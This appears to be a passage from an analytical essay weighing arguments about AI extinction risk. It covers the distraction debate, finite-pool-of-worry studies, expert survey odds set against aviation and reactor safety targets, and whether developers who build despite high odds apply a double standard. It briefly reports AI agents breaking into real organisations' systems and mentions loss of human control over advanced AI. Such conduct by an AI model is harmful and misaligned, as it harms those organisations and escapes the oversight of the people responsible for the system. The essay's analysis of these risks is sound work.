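
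### The argument from finite attention

Crowding out can happen even if everyone who worries about AI has thought carefully about the alternatives. Richards and colleagues say that most researchers who raise the alarm are probably sincere but have not considered the side effects of doing so in public.

They begin by arguing that resources and attention are limited. A government can pass only so many laws in a year, an academic can study only so many risks, and funding goes to whatever society has decided to prioritize. Attention also tends to cluster, because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. They conclude that calling extinction from AI a global priority must take resources or attention away from other problems.

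Attention is limited, but that doesn't determine which topics get less of it. An hour of television about AI extinction might replace an hour about climate change or an hour about football. It might also lead viewers to other worries about AI. A critic who bases the neglect charge on finite attention needs evidence that attention to AI extinction reduces attention to climate change or nuclear war.

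Richards and colleagues also write that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They can claim this even though attention is finite because they think that work on present problems also blocks the routes to extinction. For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by today's AI systems would make it harder for a future one to manipulate them.

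That defence works better for harms from AI than for the rest of their list. Keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command, which they think everyone can agree on, would reduce two risks. Resettling refugees does not reduce the risk from rogue AI, so the trade-off there applies in both directions and the asymmetry disappears.

Some of their best examples concern conflicts between rules, which legislators would face even with unlimited time and attention. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help stop a runaway system, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

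They also contrasted documented harms with hypothetical ones, writing in 2023, before AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026.

### The distraction argument

The commonest form of the distraction argument leaves climate change and nuclear war out altogether and concerns only harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from editorials, blog posts and press interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

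1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to aim their bills at AI systems that do not exist yet.

A second premise says that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today, and the conclusion follows.

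Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and prompted the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were prominent in debates about other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. Google's chief executive called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable", according to NBC News, and Google took the feature offline for more testing, which suggests that the company doesn't care only about the distant future.

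Their evidence about politicians comes mostly from the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

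Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction could occur. A person worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, for example, which a person worried about extinction may consider useless. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Readers who find that suspicious can check the examples for themselves.)

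Their point about ChatGPT is strong, because it explains why hype and worry rose together without either causing the other. Their use of Newsom's veto is weaker. He rejected the bill on catastrophic risk, but California's legislators had already spent time debating and passing it that they could have spent on something else, so the veto is little evidence about what the bill displaced.

### An experiment with headlines

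Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

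The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results. If the distraction argument were right, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen.

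One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value (roughly, the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not repeat this result. The same measure rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

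This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers dismiss deepfakes or biased algorithms. It is weaker evidence about whether concern for one risk crowds out concern for another, because readers can rate both as serious without choosing between them. An editor picking a front-page story or a minister picking which bill to introduce does have to choose, and might choose differently after months of alarm about extinction.

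### What happened after the alarm of 2023

Some figures from 2023 do measure scarce resources. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on data collected by Grunewald, who looked at what happened to attention to present-day AI harms and funding for work on them after the many warnings about extinction that spring. He compared Google searches, Twitter follower counts and foundation grants.

Most search topics showed no clear effect. He estimated that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for copyright and increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Several prominent critics of current AI systems gained followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

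Grunewald acknowledged that his estimates for searches relied on an unrealistic assumption, that nothing else was pushing interest in the two subjects up or down together. He also noted that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money may have reflected their priorities before the alarm. He thought each kind of evidence was weak by itself, but found them compelling together as some reason, though not proof, to think that present harms had not lost out. He also came to think that people would do better to argue about the size of the risks, because agreeing on that would settle most of the dispute about distraction.

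The figures cover one year. They count against the prediction that money and interest would immediately move away from present harms, but they can't rule out a slower shift.

### Climate change and the finite pool of worry

Almost all of this evidence compares one kind of AI harm with another, and it only partly applies to climate change and nuclear war. Extinction and biased algorithms are both AI topics, so a reader interested in one may become interested in the other. A story about rogue AI is less likely to interest readers in climate change. Even if talk of extinction from AI doesn't reduce concern about deepfakes, it could still reduce concern about the climate.

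According to the "finite pool of worry" theory in psychology, people have a limited capacity for worry, so as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test this theory on worry about climate change.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. They measured the perceived seriousness of climate change in four ways, and three of the measures did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

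But when Evensen and colleagues looked at about 124 million British tweets, they found that the share containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145 per cent before March 2020 to 0.064 per cent afterwards, while people remained nearly as worried about climate change. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An early version of their study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism.

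Smirnov and Hsieh reached a different conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*. They found that people tweeted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and took this as support for a finite pool of worry. But a count of tweets measures attention rather than worry, so the result fits the other two studies better than it first appears to. They also have some evidence about feeling, because the climate tweets from those periods expressed less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. That could mean that people had calmed down about the climate, or that the angriest of them were tweeting about the virus instead.

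War seems an even harder test. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine in autumn 2023. The odds of high rather than low concern about climate-related weather were 2.35 times as high among people who said the war had changed their lives completely as among those it had affected least. The war may have made people more alert to other dangers. But the survey took place only once, after the invasion, and people inclined to worry may have given high answers to both questions. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

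Together, these studies give the neglect charge some support. Worry about climate change seems fairly robust, perhaps because, as Evensen and colleagues suggest, it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Attention, which Richards and colleagues were writing about, is easier to displace, and losing it may have practical effects. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and others in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression alongside climate change supported climate policies less than those who read only about climate change.

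Whether AI could do the same is uncertain. The pandemic shut people in their homes for months, and no warning about AI has changed daily life on that scale, so any effect on attention to the climate is probably much smaller. The effect on attention to nuclear war is even harder to judge. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, the recent revival of research on nuclear risk has been in political science, not psychology. Concern about nuclear war may also be less settled than concern about the climate, and so easier to push aside.

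Researchers could cheaply run the missing experiment by showing people headlines about AI causing human extinction and then asking how much money or legislative time should go to climate change and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi came close by also asking participants how important other societal issues were, but they discuss only the results about AI.

### Whether anyone argues like this about other problems

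People who worry about AI often reply that the distraction argument would sound absurd about any other pair of problems. Nobody tells a campaigner against drink-driving to keep quiet because she is distracting the public from speeding. If anything, her campaign makes people think harder about road deaths in general. On this view, the distraction argument is a double standard, because critics apply it to AI but would never apply it elsewhere.

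Some people do argue that focusing on one risk leads to neglect of others. In *CALLING THE ODDS ON DOOMSDAY*, the British environmentalist Jonathon Porritt recalls being criticised for saying that no other threat compared with the climate crisis. His critic thought him so obsessed with it that he was ignoring nuclear war and AI. Porritt denied ignoring nuclear war but admitted ignoring AI. Richards and colleagues apply the same reasoning to asteroids, arguing that making asteroid defence a major global priority would take resources from problems like climate change.

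A critic can also reply that the drink-driving campaigner has an easy case because both problems are plainly real. Suppose a resident of a harbour town wants half of every meeting on flood defences spent on a sea monster. His neighbours will call the monster a distraction, and they will be right if it doesn't exist. Many critics of AI worry see extinction in roughly that way. But then calling it a distraction adds nothing to their case, which depends on whether they are right to dismiss the risk.

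A critic may also reasonably fear that when governments listen to people who warn about extinction, they stop listening to people who study discrimination. Researchers on AI safety and AI ethics are often rivals, and Richards and colleagues point out that leading figures in AI ethics were conspicuously missing from the 2023 statement. By contrast, the same people tend to campaign against drink-driving and speeding, so publicity for one cause helps the other. The critic's concern has less force for nuclear war and climate change, because experts on both signed the statement.

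The best reply is that some kinds of time are fixed. Newspapers can print more stories about AI if readers want them, but a legislature cannot add weeks to the year. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which left one for democracy, civil rights and fairness. An international meeting may have good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, and the organisers said that other bodies were already handling the rest. Even so, those three sessions were not available for other problems.

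Price accepts that time and money are finite, but unlike critics who want to drop the long-term risks, he argues that it is wasteful to handle present and future AI separately if the same institutions have to govern both. This is sensible advice for a regulator writing rules about AI, but it doesn't help a parliament that has one free week and must choose between an AI bill and a climate bill. Crowding out is most likely in that situation, and a critic who could name a climate bill displaced by an AI bill would have a much stronger case than one who counts headlines.

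## Checking whether the odds being compared are alike

Both risks in the aeroplane comparison are 10 per cent, but that may not be reason enough to treat them alike. One figure may cover a single flight and the other a whole century, or one may be based on crash records and the other on a questionnaire.

### Where the aeroplane's 10 per cent came from

Harari, Harris and Raskin took their figure from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI. In the summer of 2022 the group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies (17 per cent), some of them partial, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Respondents did not have to work for a leading AI company, though Harari and colleagues described them as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies".

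The survey asked about disaster in three ways:

| What the question asked for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 5% |
| The chance of future AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| The chance of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |

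Only the question about control had a median of 10 per cent, and only a random subset of respondents saw it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that 162 people had answered it, so the "half of the engineers" were about 80 people. The median was also higher than the one for extinction from AI in general, even though extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and so can't be more probable. AI Impacts suggested that this could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that people may find a detailed story more believable than a vague one.

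The essay's claim was loose but not baseless, because 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to the "extremely bad" outcome, while 25 per cent put that chance at zero. A more accurate aeroplane analogy would have a quarter of the engineers saying the plane won't crash. It would also have no arrival time, since the questions about extinction set no date, and some of the disasters would leave the passengers alive but permanently at someone else's mercy. In the survey's introduction, AI Impacts asked respondents only for their "current best guesses".

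Some researchers distrust these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a large association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the people who answered would be more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the worry about who took part, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint that the questions themselves make the danger seem more real.

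### The latest survey

AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent. The mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, answered by 1,489 people, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. So what Harari and colleagues wrote in 2023 is now roughly true, and it holds for a much larger group of respondents.

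The new survey has weaknesses too. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers also varied widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile was 1 per cent and the 75th was 25 per cent, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

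A survey at University College London seems to point the other way. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how her team asked more than 4,000 researchers about AI. Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. The two results are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in ten and still be more concerned about something else.

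### Safety targets and their units

Almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Regulators have set numerical benchmarks for the risks they will tolerate from planes and reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks, per reactor per year, are 1 in 10,000 for core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to break down, and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. For airliners, American and European guidance says that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should have about a 1 in a billion chance of happening per flight hour.

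Per machine per year, the aviation target of one in a billion is looser than the 1 in 10,000 target for core damage, although the number is 100,000 times smaller. The aviation figure covers one flight hour and a single type of failure. It was derived from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of those accidents attributed to the aircraft's own systems, which gave 1 in 10 million per hour. That allowance was then divided among an assumed total of about 100 possible catastrophic failures. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year therefore has a yearly allowance of 3,000 in 10 million, or about 1 in 3,300, for all these failures together.

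Probabilities of AI catastrophe need the same treatment. For example, Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10 per cent covers ten years, but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", which ends in about four years. The table converts several figures to a yearly rate, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year.

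| Figure | Original unit | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2030 | About four years | About 1 in 40 |
| 10% within the next decade | Ten years | About 1 in 95 |
| 10% within a century | A hundred years | About 1 in 950 |
| AI Impacts median of 10% | None | Cannot be converted |
| Airliner destroyed by any failure of its systems | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | About 1 in 3,300 per aircraft |
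| Core damage | Per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| Large early release | Per reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 per reactor |

Comparing Hubinger's estimate to a single flight with a 10 per cent chance of crashing is therefore misleading. A closer comparison is flying once a week for ten years on an airline that loses about one flight in 5,000. That sounds less suicidal, but it is still about a thousand times as dangerous as flying on real airlines, which have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure should find the risk intolerable under either comparison.

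### Russell's standard and Lewis's small risks

Stuart Russell's nuclear-plant version of the charge uses a yearly rate. It starts from a one in ten million chance of a meltdown, which is a thousand times lower than the regulator's benchmark for core damage.

The historical record is worse than either figure. Five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Not everyone accepted this rate. Germany closed its reactors after Fukushima, though many other countries kept theirs running.

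Suppose that Russell had started from the regulator's 1 in 10,000 and then been 10 to 100 times stricter about extinction, as he was in his own calculation. His limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. Hubinger's estimate, at about 1 per cent a year, is 1,000 to 10,000 times too high by that limit and 1 million to 10 million times too high by Russell's own, which was between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The choice of benchmark changes the multiple a thousandfold, but the estimate fails both tests. (Russell's method is also lenient in one respect, since extinction would kill far more than a hundred times as many people as a meltdown.)

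The choice of benchmark matters more for a moderate sceptic. If he puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 over a century, the risk is about 1 in 100,000 per year. That is just within the limit derived from the regulator's figure, but at least a thousand times too high by Russell's. Anyone who brings the charge against him has to defend their benchmark first.

Gregory Lewis argued in a 2022 forum post, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, that people often act on risks of around one in a million. Air travel shows why this is sensible. Airlines operate about 40 million flights a year, so a one in a million chance of a crash on each would mean about 40 crashes a year, which regulators would not accept. A passenger can still reasonably board at those odds while expecting the airline to pay for inspections. Similarly, a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million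 can be happy for development to continue, but the low probability is not enough reason to oppose all spending on safety.

### Measured odds and guessed odds

Even when the units match, the numbers may come from very different kinds of sources. Giansiracusa, who called the AI estimates made up, added that AI experts benefit when people think AI is powerful, while airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky. His point about incentives is reasonable, but it should apply more to people in industry than to academics. AI Impacts found in 2023 that both groups gave medians of at least 5 per cent.

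The contrast between data and guesswork is real, though aviation relies on calculation more than he implies. Nobody has checked the one-in-a-billion target by counting crashes, because a single airliner would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of tested parts. AI researchers have nothing similar for extinction, and estimates of that risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent among the audience before a Harvard event about existential risk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2 per cent. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap.

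Because of this difference, a person need not treat 10 per cent as an established fact, and a regulator need not write a numerical limit into law when nobody could check whether a company had met it. But calling the number a guess does not justify acting as if the true chance were zero, because a guess can be too low as well as too high.

People who make the odds charge often reply that uncertainty about an aircraft's safety would be a reason to ground it. If the engineers said that they had no idea whether a new plane would crash, no regulator would let it carry passengers. Harari and colleagues make a similar point about drug companies, which have to test a medicine before they can sell it. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in five months, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model without waiting for investigators to finish their work or for a reliable estimate of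 how often it would crash.

The 737 MAX comparison is a good reply to someone who says that unknown odds are a reason to carry on. But the 737 MAX had crashed twice, and everybody already knew that aeroplanes could crash. Regulators can't demand proof of safety from everyone, because a baker could never prove that his new loaf won't start a plague. A sceptic who thinks extinction from AI is about as likely as that plague won't be persuaded by the comparison, but he then has to explain why so many people in the field disagree. AI Impacts says it ran its survey partly because people had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried. On the same page, it says that the forecasts are rough and that more careful analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

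### One flight and a long programme

A passenger makes one decision at the gate and can't reverse it in flight, whereas AI companies make many decisions over several years and can, at least in principle, test a system, delay it or abandon it. In the Axios article's version of the comparison, which partly allows for this difference, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that there is a one in ten chance that "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe". A passenger could sensibly take today's flight and still want Boeing to stop work on the next generation. Likewise, someone can use today's AI systems without accepting the risk from much more powerful ones.

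A long programme justifies different treatment if most of the danger lies ahead and the people in charge can say what would make them stop. If they can't, "we will learn as we go" is only an excuse. According to Axios, Hubinger has said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This makes it hard to know what the company would need to see before continuing or giving up. Stopping may also become harder as customers and governments come to depend on the systems.

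A small annual risk can become large over decades, just as smoking is dangerous even though no single cigarette is likely to kill the smoker. A 1 per cent annual chance of extinction sounds tolerable to some people, but over 50 years it comes to about 39 per cent.

### What the risk buys

A holiday or a business meeting, which is what a passenger usually gets out of a flight, is not worth a 10 per cent chance of death, but a patient with a failing heart might accept the same odds from an operation. Harari and colleagues agree that AI could help defeat cancer and solve the climate crisis, but say that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. However, benefits can matter even when failure would be fatal, as they do for the patient, who may be right to have the operation.

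Some arithmetic shows how large the benefit would have to be. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive now means 800 million expected deaths. To balance that, AI would have to prevent about 890 million deaths in the 90 per cent of cases where all goes well. About 60 million people die each year, so this is roughly 15 years' worth. Someone who really expects AI to cure most diseases could think this possible. (The sum leaves out future generations, who would make extinction much worse.)

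But a big benefit justifies a risk only if people have to take that risk to get it. Suppose that a year's delay, spent on safety research, would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. The delay would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the 60 million people who would die during that year, even if AI could have saved all of them. By this measure, delay is worthwhile unless a year of it reduces the risk by less than three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone defending a fast pace therefore needs to consider how much the extra time would help, as well as how good AI could be.

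AI researchers are divided on the best pace for AI development. Portfolio reports that when the latest survey asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. Since half of them put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, some apparently think the benefits are worth the risk or that going slower wouldn't reduce it.

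The benefit is only an excuse when the people who decide receive a large share of it and everyone else bears the risk. A patient risks his own life for his own benefit, after signing a consent form, whereas an AI developer risks the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom have had no say.

### What happens if nobody boards

Someone who refuses to board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing is normally safe in the terminal. But if the plane is the last one out of a city under bombardment, boarding may be safer than staying. Defenders of rapid AI development often say the world is in a similar position, because China will build the technology if the West holds back.

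Harari and colleagues reply that releasing uncontrolled AI into society could be the reason the West loses to China. This addresses the fear of losing the race, but they don't show that the West would be safer if China were ahead. Whether it would be depends on how dangerous each country's systems were and whether the two could agree to slow down.

The alternative justifies different treatment when it really is as dangerous as claimed and the person can't do much about it, but not when the person is helping to create it. For example, a man who sells the shells used in a bombardment can't easily cite the bombardment to justify taking the last plane out.

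### People who deny the odds

The odds charge doesn't apply to a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but the New York Times version of it gives him another reason to respond, because he should explain why he doesn't trust AI researchers about AI. In that version, passengers learn the odds from the engineers who built the plane. Most people would then refuse to board, even if the plane looked fine, because they trust engineers about planes. The sceptic can say that aviation engineers have a long record of being right, while AI researchers disagree widely and are guessing about something that has never happened. This is a respectable answer as long as he doesn't quote the same researchers whenever they say something reassuring.

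He should also check what the low estimates assume. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low numbers are no argument against regulation, just as a plane's good record under regular inspections is no reason to cancel them. High estimates can be conditional too. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

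### Developers who state high odds and keep building

The charge applies much better to people who give high odds and run AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic (25 per cent) and Elon Musk of xAI (up to 20 per cent). Amodei gave Axios his figure in 2025 as the chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include disasters short of extinction, so it isn't quite comparable to the odds of a plane crash that kills everyone.

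Employees who work to reduce the risk have less to explain than the people who decide to deploy the systems. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He has also said that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. His position is consistent, like that of a mechanic who repairs a plane he would refuse to board.

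Heads of AI companies usually defend building the technology by saying that others would build it less safely. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers in the lead. On this view, the aeroplane comparison is wrong because everybody is already on board, the plane is about to leave, and the only choice left is whether to help fly it.

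A company can make a good argument for staying in the field if its leaving would raise the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if a careful company shuts down and 20 per cent if it stays. Then it should stay, even though no airline could operate with a 20 per cent chance of a crash, and its head can consistently refuse a flight with much better odds. If the company's presence instead makes its rivals hurry and raises the risk to 30 per cent, it should leave or change what it does, however careful its own engineers are. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company that earns billions from staying is not the best judge of them. Several developers also use this defence about one another, though at most one of them can be the most careful.

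The defence is easier to believe when a company tries to change the race it complains about. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks this isn't enough. According to SMARTmania, he thinks the companies could stop on their own and exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination.

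Irving may underestimate what rivals would do if one company stopped, but he is right that stopping is possible. A company head who relies on the defence should therefore give two numbers: the chance of catastrophe if his company continues and the chance if it stops. The 25 per cent that Amodei gave Axios is at most one of these two numbers.

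## Telling a double standard from a disagreement about probabilities

On the simplest account of rational choice, a person accepts a risk when p × L < B, where p is the probability of disaster, L is the loss it would cause and B is the benefit of taking the risk. Two people who choose differently about AI may disagree about any of the three, and an observer can't tell which from their choices alone.

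In the table, four people decide whether to accept the risk that AI will kill them. The unit is a holiday abroad, so a loss of 20,000 means that dying would be as bad for that person as missing 20,000 such holidays.

| | Chance that AI kills them | Loss | Benefit of AI | Chance × loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 20,000 | 100 | 2,000 | Refuses |
| Sam | 0.1% | 20,000 | 100 | 20 | Accepts |
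| Leo | 10% | 500 | 100 | 50 | Accepts |
| Nina | 10% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Accepts |

Sam thinks Ruth has the probability wrong, Leo minds dying less than she does, and Nina expects far greater benefits from AI. All of them apply the same rule, so none has a double standard. Someone would have a double standard if they agreed with Ruth on all three numbers and used her rule for every other danger, but accepted AI anyway.

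### Working backwards from a flight

Hardly anyone writes down such numbers, but a person's other choices limit what the numbers could be. If a man wants to take a flight and declines only because it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then by the rule, 1/10,000 of his loss from dying must be more than the value of the trip. He therefore counts death as a loss greater than the value of 10,000 such trips.

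He also says that AI is worth 100 trips to him, and he is happy to accept its risks. That gives:

- Accepting AI means that p × L is less than 100 trips.
- Refusing the flight means that L is more than 10,000 trips.
- So p must be less than 100/10,000, or 1 per cent.

Someone has to revise something if he puts the chance of AI killing him at 5 per cent, but not if he puts it at one in a million.

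The accuser needs to know the benefit as well as the flight. Nina would refuse this flight too, but she values AI at 5,000 trips, so the same sum allows her any probability up to 50 per cent. (Since she counts her death as exactly 20,000 trips, her true limit is 25 per cent, and her 10 per cent is still within it.)

The method also applies to people who oppose AI. A woman who takes flights with a one in a million chance of death must value her life at less than a million trips. If she values AI at 100 trips and rejects it for her own safety, she must think its chance of killing her is above 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. If she thinks the chance is lower, she is holding AI to a stricter standard than flying.

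### Counting everyone else's death

Extinction would also kill the man's family and everybody else. If he thinks that is ten times as bad as his own death, his limit falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If he thinks it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is 1 in 100,000. If he counts all 8 billion lives equally with his own, the limit is about 1 in 800 billion, and almost nobody could accept AI under that limit.

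But the last figure includes everyone's deaths and only one person's benefits. If AI is worth 100 trips to each of the 8 billion people, the total benefit grows as fast as the total loss, and the limit goes back to 1 per cent. It falls below that only if including more people increases the losses proportionally more than the benefits. Including future generations might do this, since extinction would prevent them from living at all, but AI could also improve their lives, so anyone who counts their losses has to count their benefits too.

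The calculation also assumes that:

- the man refused the flight because of the odds and not because he is afraid of flying;
- he dislikes each extra bit of risk equally, though many people will pay more to remove the last bit than to reduce a larger risk by the same amount;
- dying in 2050 is as bad for him as dying next week, which is unlikely if he is 70;
- rejecting AI would remove the risk from it.

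The 1 per cent is therefore only a rough limit. If the man says 2 per cent, an error in one of these assumptions may well explain it, but the assumptions would have to be badly wrong to explain 20 per cent.

### Two questions for the accused

Asking people what they think is easier than inferring it from behaviour such as the holidays they take. An accuser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent could first ask the accused for his own estimate, then ask whether he would still accept the risk if 10 per cent were correct.

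| His own probability | Would he accept 10 per cent? | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | No | Only the probability. The accuser should drop the odds charge and argue about the evidence. |
| Much lower | Yes | The probability, and also the loss or the benefit. If he would refuse a flight at 10 per cent, he should say what makes AI different. |
| About 10 per cent | Yes | The loss or the benefit. The flight comparison applies to him directly. |
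| About 10 per cent | No | Nothing, in principle. If he is building AI anyway, his conduct conflicts with his own answer. |

The conditional question can mislead if the accuser words it carelessly. A sceptic who tries to imagine a 10 per cent risk may picture a much more powerful technology than he expects, with larger benefits as well, and accept the risk because of them. He should say whether his estimate of the benefits has changed. He can also easily give an answer he doesn't mean, because he is sure that the real risk is tiny. Asking whether he would support a pause or leave his job at 10 per cent makes that harder.

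The same question applies in reverse to people who worry about AI. If a woman who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent would accept AI if she thought the risk was 1 in 1,000, as the sceptic does, they disagree only about the probability. If she would still refuse at one in a million, better evidence about AI is unlikely to resolve their disagreement, and they should discuss what AI is worth and how bad extinction would be.

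### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The 11 concerned participants were experts, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

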